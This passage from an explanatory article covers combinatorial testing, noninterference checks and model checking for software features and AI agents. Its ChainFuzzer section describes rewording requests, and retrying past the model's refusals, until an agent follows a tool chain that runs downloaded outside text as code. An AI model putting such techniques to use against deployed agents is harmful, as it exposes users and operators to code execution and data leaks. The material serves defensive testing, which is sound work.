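- In tests 3 to 8, each feature is on in exactly three tests, and no two features have the same three.

There are 20 ways to choose three tests out of six, so each feature can be turned on in a different set of three. Any two features are then tested in all four on/off combinations. Test 1 has both off, and test 2 has both on. Because their sets of three differ, at least one of the other six tests has only the first feature on, and at least one has only the second.

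Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give a formula for the fewest tests that cover all pairs of k on/off features. It is the smallest n for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Seven tests can handle only C(6, 4) = 15 features, while eight can handle C(7, 4) = 35. So eight is the minimum for 20 features. The documentation of a mathematics program, SageMath's *Covering arrays*, includes a computer check of an eight-test array for 20 features.

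Covering all pairs doesn't cover all groups of three. Suppose three of the 20 features belong to a chat service and have these settings:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest accounts | off | on | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| Shared links | off | on | on | on | off | on | off | off |
| Link approval | off | on | on | on | off | off | on | off |

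The table includes every pair of settings, but link approval is on in every test where guest accounts and shared links are both on. If a bug lets guests open private links only when approval is off, all eight tests will still pass.

Covering larger groups takes more tests, but still far fewer than testing every configuration. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a panel of 34 on/off switches with about 17 billion possible settings. For that panel, 33 tests cover every group of three switches and 85 cover every group of four. A team with 20 on/off features could use the same 33 tests and ignore the other 14 switches.

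### How many factors does a fault need?

Whether pairs are enough depends on how many things have to coincide before a fault appears. NIST began studying this in 1999. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than a certain number of factors, meaning particular input values or settings:

| System | One | Two | Three | Four | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
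| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Network security software | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |

Testing all pairs would therefore have triggered nearly all the failures in the medical devices but only 62% of those in the network security software. In a sixth system, where researchers had planted the errors, it would have triggered 53%. Kuhn and colleagues also examined 3,045 reported flaws that let someone make a system unavailable. One factor was enough to trigger 93% of them, and none needed more than three.

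According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work examined thousands of failure reports and found that no failure involved more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all groups of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", though such testing can't guarantee finding every defect. For teams that can't run that many tests, Kuhn and colleagues suggest starting with pairs, moving to larger groups as long as new errors appear, and then perhaps trying groups one size larger.

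These figures are useful for ordinary bugs, but there are reasons to doubt that they apply to permission guarantees. They count only failures that somebody noticed. A crash is easy to notice, but when Bob's mail program forwards an encrypted message in plain text, the mail still arrives and nobody complains. Attackers also look for the combinations that testers missed, rather than coming across them by chance as users do. If a team finds 98% of its faults by testing groups of four, an attacker needs only one of the rest. The figures for reported security flaws are more reassuring, but they cover only one kind of flaw, which doesn't expose data.

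For agents, the order of events also matters. Kuhn and colleagues describe a sequence covering array, a set of tests that includes every order of every group of a chosen number of events, with other events allowed in between. Two tests are enough for pairs, since a team can list the events in any order and then reverse the list. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three. The tests would include a consultant joining a chat channel before the agent posts a customer report and joining afterwards, since the consultant can see the report either way.

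A tester can choose the order of events only when the test itself triggers each one. An agent chooses its own tool calls, and its choice can change with the wording of a request. A covering array needs a fixed list of settings for each feature, so it can't include every possible wording.

### How often do features interact in real code?

Researchers also use a larger version of the e-mail system with Encrypt and Forward. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz, 2021) describes this version as having seven optional features and ten known unwanted interactions. Seven features make only 21 pairs, so unwanted interactions are common in this system, though a system used to study the problem may have more of them than most.

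Another example comes from BusyBox, a collection of Unix tools with over 1,000 options. Its file-listing program can sort files and can list the contents of subfolders. With both options on, it fails to release some memory, because the clean-up code for subfolders relies on the first item in a list staying first, and sorting can move it.

The researchers' own tool analyses the code paths of earlier products to predict which features will clash in a new one. It predicted all 19 known unwanted interactions in three product lines. When they withheld the rules about forbidden combinations, the tool still detected 75–100% of these interactions by looking for data that one feature writes and another reads. These results don't show how many unknown interactions it would find.

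Security features also share code with one another. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, went through about 2.1 million lines of code in nine Java systems, including the server for Signal, and marked every line that belonged to a security feature. They found that 21.12% of this code overlapped with another security feature. The share differed greatly by type:

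| Type of security feature | Share of its code inside another security feature |
|---|---|
| Security monitoring | 68.60% |
| Secure data handling | 43.60% |
| Cryptography | 22.48% |
| Protection of system state | 18.36% |
| Access control | 11.03% |

Most of this overlap is deliberate. For example, a login routine records failed attempts, and Signal's server checks a user's permissions before deleting a backup. The 21.12% therefore measures how often a programmer who edits one security feature may be changing another at the same time, not how often faults occur. One researcher did most of the marking, and a second reviewed it. All nine systems are popular and mature, so other software may differ. The count also leaves out overlap between security features and ordinary ones, such as mail forwarding. That kind of overlap caused many of the failures in earlier examples.

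A tester who finds an interaction also needs to know what should have happened. *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) describes an electronic door lock with one feature that unlocks the door when a resident's car arrives and another that locks it when sensors detect a possible intruder. If both happen at once, somebody has to decide which matters more. In the paper's design, the feature with the higher priority controls the lock. This always resolves the conflict, but a tester still has to check that the result is the safe outcome.

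### Searching for dangerous chains of tools

*ChainFuzzer* applies this kind of search to agents. A fuzzer is a program that tests software by trying many varied inputs. The one that Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) built in *ChainFuzzer* has three stages:

1. **Find chains of tools that end in a sensitive action.** The fuzzer reads each tool's code for actions such as running a command or querying a database, and keeps the tools whose inputs can influence that action. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would use.
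2. **Search for requests that trigger them.** A language model writes a request, and the agent tries to carry it out. The fuzzer compares the agent's calls with the intended chain and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
3. **Record evidence.** The fuzzer sends test data along the chain and checks whether it affects the sensitive action. It saves the request, the calls and the evidence so that a developer can repeat the test.

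For instance, a user might ask an agent to find a fix for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. The fuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains and reliable requests for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these (82.74%) needed several tools. With the search for chains turned off, the fuzzer found only 63 flaws. Testing took an average of 3.4 hours per application.

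The second stage also shows how much wording matters. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in only 27.05% of runs with the first draft of a request, but in 95.45% after the request was revised. A team that tries one request and sees nothing go wrong may never have tested the chain.

Not all 365 flaws break a permission guarantee. About 62% began with input from the user. A user who can run commands through an agent that a company hosts for the public has broken an important guarantee, but Alice breaks none by doing so on her own laptop, where she could have typed the command herself. The other 38% began with outside material such as web pages, which is closer to Alice's problem with strangers' comments. Because the fuzzer keeps trying when the model refuses, a confirmed flaw shows that the tools permit the harm, not that the agent would often cause it.

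To measure false positives, Wu and colleagues checked the 200 sampled chains by hand. Of the 740 links between tools, 714 were real (96.49%), and 183 chains had no false link (91.50%). These figures measure the accuracy of the first stage, not the false-alarm rate for the final 365 flaws, which also had to pass the third stage. In that stage, the fuzzer has to observe an effect for code execution flaws, but for system command flaws, the largest group with 121, the test data only has to influence the command.

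Coverage is harder to judge because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these applications. The fuzzer looks for five kinds of sensitive action: running commands, running code, making network requests, querying databases and filling in templates. It has no category for posting salaries in a channel or revealing a job search in an expense report. It also can't confirm a flaw that needs a login missing from the test environment, and it found no reliable request for 175 chains. The one application without a confirmed flaw may therefore still have flaws.

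Wu and colleagues recommend fixing problems where tools connect. A tool should accept only the values it needs, with a record of where each one came from, instead of reading whatever earlier tools left in a shared folder.

### A rule checked on every output

*ChainFuzzer* comes with a list of dangerous actions. A team can also test its own guarantees by writing each one as an invariant, a rule that must hold whichever features are on, and having software check every output against it.

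For Facebook, the rule is that no page served to one user contains another user's token. Testers could create accounts with easily recognisable tokens and search every page their automated tests load.

Some test still has to produce the bad page. The leak required the profile preview, the birthday box and the new uploader together. A list of tests that covers only pairs could miss that combination, as the one in the chat-service example did. A list that covers groups of three would include it only if somebody had treated the birthday box as a factor. A tester could easily leave the box out, since it isn't a setting that anyone turns on. The check is therefore worth running on every page that any test loads, including tests written for other purposes, and worth leaving on after release.

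A text search will miss a token that a feature has encoded in another form, so comparing owners at the point where software inserts a token into a page is better. Some promises, such as "no answer reveals a salary", have no such point, because an agent can hint at a salary without writing any number that a search could find.

### Two runs that differ only in a secret

A paired-run test can detect such hints. Testers apply the definition of noninterference directly: they run the system twice, changing only a secret, and compare everything an outsider can see. For example, they might change the numbers in the salary list, have Carol ask the same questions both times, and compare her answers, notifications and search results. They don't have to predict how a salary might leak, because any difference between the runs needs an explanation.

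A test can miss a leak if it uses the wrong secrets. With the agent that greets partners only when the chief executive earns over a million dollars, a test using salaries of $300,000 and $400,000 would produce two runs that look the same. Kuhn and colleagues recommend testing values at and just beside each boundary, because programmers often make mistakes there. Here, those values would be $1,000,000 and $1,000,001. But a tester who doesn't know about the boundary may have to try many pairs.

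Sometimes the company wants to release part of the secret, such as average pay. That average would normally differ between the two runs, and the change would hide other differences. Testers can avoid this by swapping two people's salaries, which leaves the average unchanged. Carol's view should then stay exactly the same.

Ordinary programs also produce harmless differences between runs, such as the time of day or a random message number. Testers can remove these by using the same clock time and random numbers in both runs. An agent's model may phrase the same answer differently each time, so testers have to run each version many times and compare how often a given output appears. If the greeting appears in 45 of 50 runs with one salary and in 5 of 50 with the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A leak that changes one answer in 1,000 would be very hard to detect in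 a test of that size.

### Rerunning every permission test

Teams usually check that a new feature works. They also need to check that it hasn't given anyone access they should not have, by rerunning the permission tests for all the old features.

Suppose a document service has six kinds of principal: owners, editors, readers, guests, former members and agents. With five kinds of resource and four actions, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 yes-or-no questions, such as "May a guest delete a comment?", each with an expected answer. If the service adds shared links, people who hold a link become a seventh kind of principal, and the team has to answer 20 new questions. It should also retest the original 120, because a link might restore a former member's access.

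A code review can easily miss such effects. Hermann, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *The Security Feature Location Problem*, examined Traccar, a program for tracking vehicles and phones. Its permission checks are in 66 places across 24 files. If a programmer adds a new way to get location data and forgets the check, the existing checks still work and their tests still pass. Only a test that tries to get the data through the new route will fail.

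A team should repeat the whole set of tests whenever it adds a tool, a type of member or a way of sharing, and should try each forbidden action through every available route. For a smart lock, that means removing a guest in the vendor's app and then trying to open the door through every other system that can control it. For a coding agent, the team can use its list of sandbox assumptions to identify outside changes, such as a new editor extension, that also require a rerun.

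Testing a new feature with the existing ones doesn't require many more configurations. A twenty-first feature adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three, but eight tests still cover every pair. The team only needs to choose which of the eight tests turn the new feature on.

### What model checking adds

A test checks one sequence of events, while a model checker searches a simplified description of the system for any sequence that breaks a rule.

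Suppose Alice's agent can read customer records, post in the staff channel and add a guest to it. A small model of this setup tracks three yes-or-no facts, which give eight possible states: whether the agent has read the records, whether the records are in the channel, and whether a guest is in the channel. The checker tries the agent's calls in every possible order and looks for a state in which the channel has both the records and a guest. It finds a leak when a guest joins after the records are posted. If the team forbids that, the checker finds another leak when a guest joins before the records are posted.

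*WebSpec* (Veronese, Farinier and colleagues, 2022) tests combinations of security features in web browsers, which have accumulated many such features over the years. Sites store small pieces of data called cookies in the browser, often to keep someone logged in. One security feature hides certain cookies from scripts, the programs on a web page. Eight years after browsers introduced this feature, researchers found that scripts could still read those cookies through another function, which returned the server's response headers.

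*WebSpec* describes the browser in Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model includes cookies, page frames, messages between pages and several security policies. Scripts in the model can call any modeled function in any order, so the results don't depend on how a particular website behaves. The researchers wrote ten invariants and used a solver to look for violations.

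They found two new flaws caused by interactions between browser features, along with three that others had already reported. When they adjusted the model to match older browsers, it also reproduced five past flaws.

One of the new flaws involved a kind of cookie that only one exact host should be able to set. This rule should stop a company's blog from setting a cookie for its shop. An older feature lets pages from the blog and the shop declare that they belong to the same site. The browser used this declared identity when deciding whether one page could control the other, but used the shop page's original identity when checking the cookie. A script from the blog could therefore set the shop's cookie. Telephone engineers had the same problem of conflicting identities with "the called user". Google had already announced plans to turn the older feature off by default in Chrome, and the researchers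 used the model to verify that this would restore the cookie's guarantee.

The other new flaw was in a planned change to the HTML standard. Some pages come from data inside the browser instead of from a server, and they are supposed to inherit the security policy of the page that opened them. The current standard ensured this, but the change would have broken it. Checking a model can therefore reveal a bad combination of features before anyone writes the code.

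Fixing one flaw can also leave another in place. An early draft of a security policy that limits how scripts can alter a page applied only in certain secure settings, which allowed a known bypass. When Veronese and colleagues removed that restriction from the model, the solver found another bypass, through a frame from the same site with a looser policy. They proposed a fix and proved in the model that it works.

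The solver can end its search in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| It finds a counterexample | The rule fails in the model |
| It proves there is none | The rule very probably holds in the model, but errors in the solver or translation software are possible |
| It keeps running | It has found no counterexample up to a certain length |
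| It gives up | Nothing follows (this never happened in the study) |

For one rule about cookies, the solver proved within two minutes that no counterexample exists. A second search method checked sequences of up to 50 events in the same time. The researchers then wrote a full proof in Coq, which removes the need to trust the solver.

These results concern the model, which may differ from real browsers, so the researchers had software turn each counterexample into a test and run it in Chrome and Firefox. The tests confirmed all five current flaws. The counterexamples are as short as possible, which makes them easier to understand. But successful tests can't show that the model matches the browser in every respect, and the solver can't find a flaw that involves a feature the model leaves out.

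### What tests of an agent can't show

With a model checker, testers can assume that a language model may make any call at any time, whereas running the actual agent shows only what it did in those runs.

Suppose a combination of features makes an agent leak a secret once in 1,000 runs on average. Even if a covering array includes that combination, running the test once has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the leak. The team would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. After 3,000 clean runs, the leak rate could still be almost 0.1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 leaks a day for a service that handles a million such requests daily.

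Even this limit applies only to requests like those in the test, sent to the same version of the model. Real users will phrase their requests differently, and no finite number of runs can cover every possible text. When the developer replaces the model, the measurements have to be repeated.

Teams can get firmer results by testing the software around the model separately, replacing the model with a simple program that attempts forbidden calls in every order the covering arrays require. The results are repeatable, and a blocked call should stay blocked however a future model behaves. But this only covers calls the software can recognise as forbidden. The test can't show what a real model will write in a permitted message after reading data it is allowed to use.
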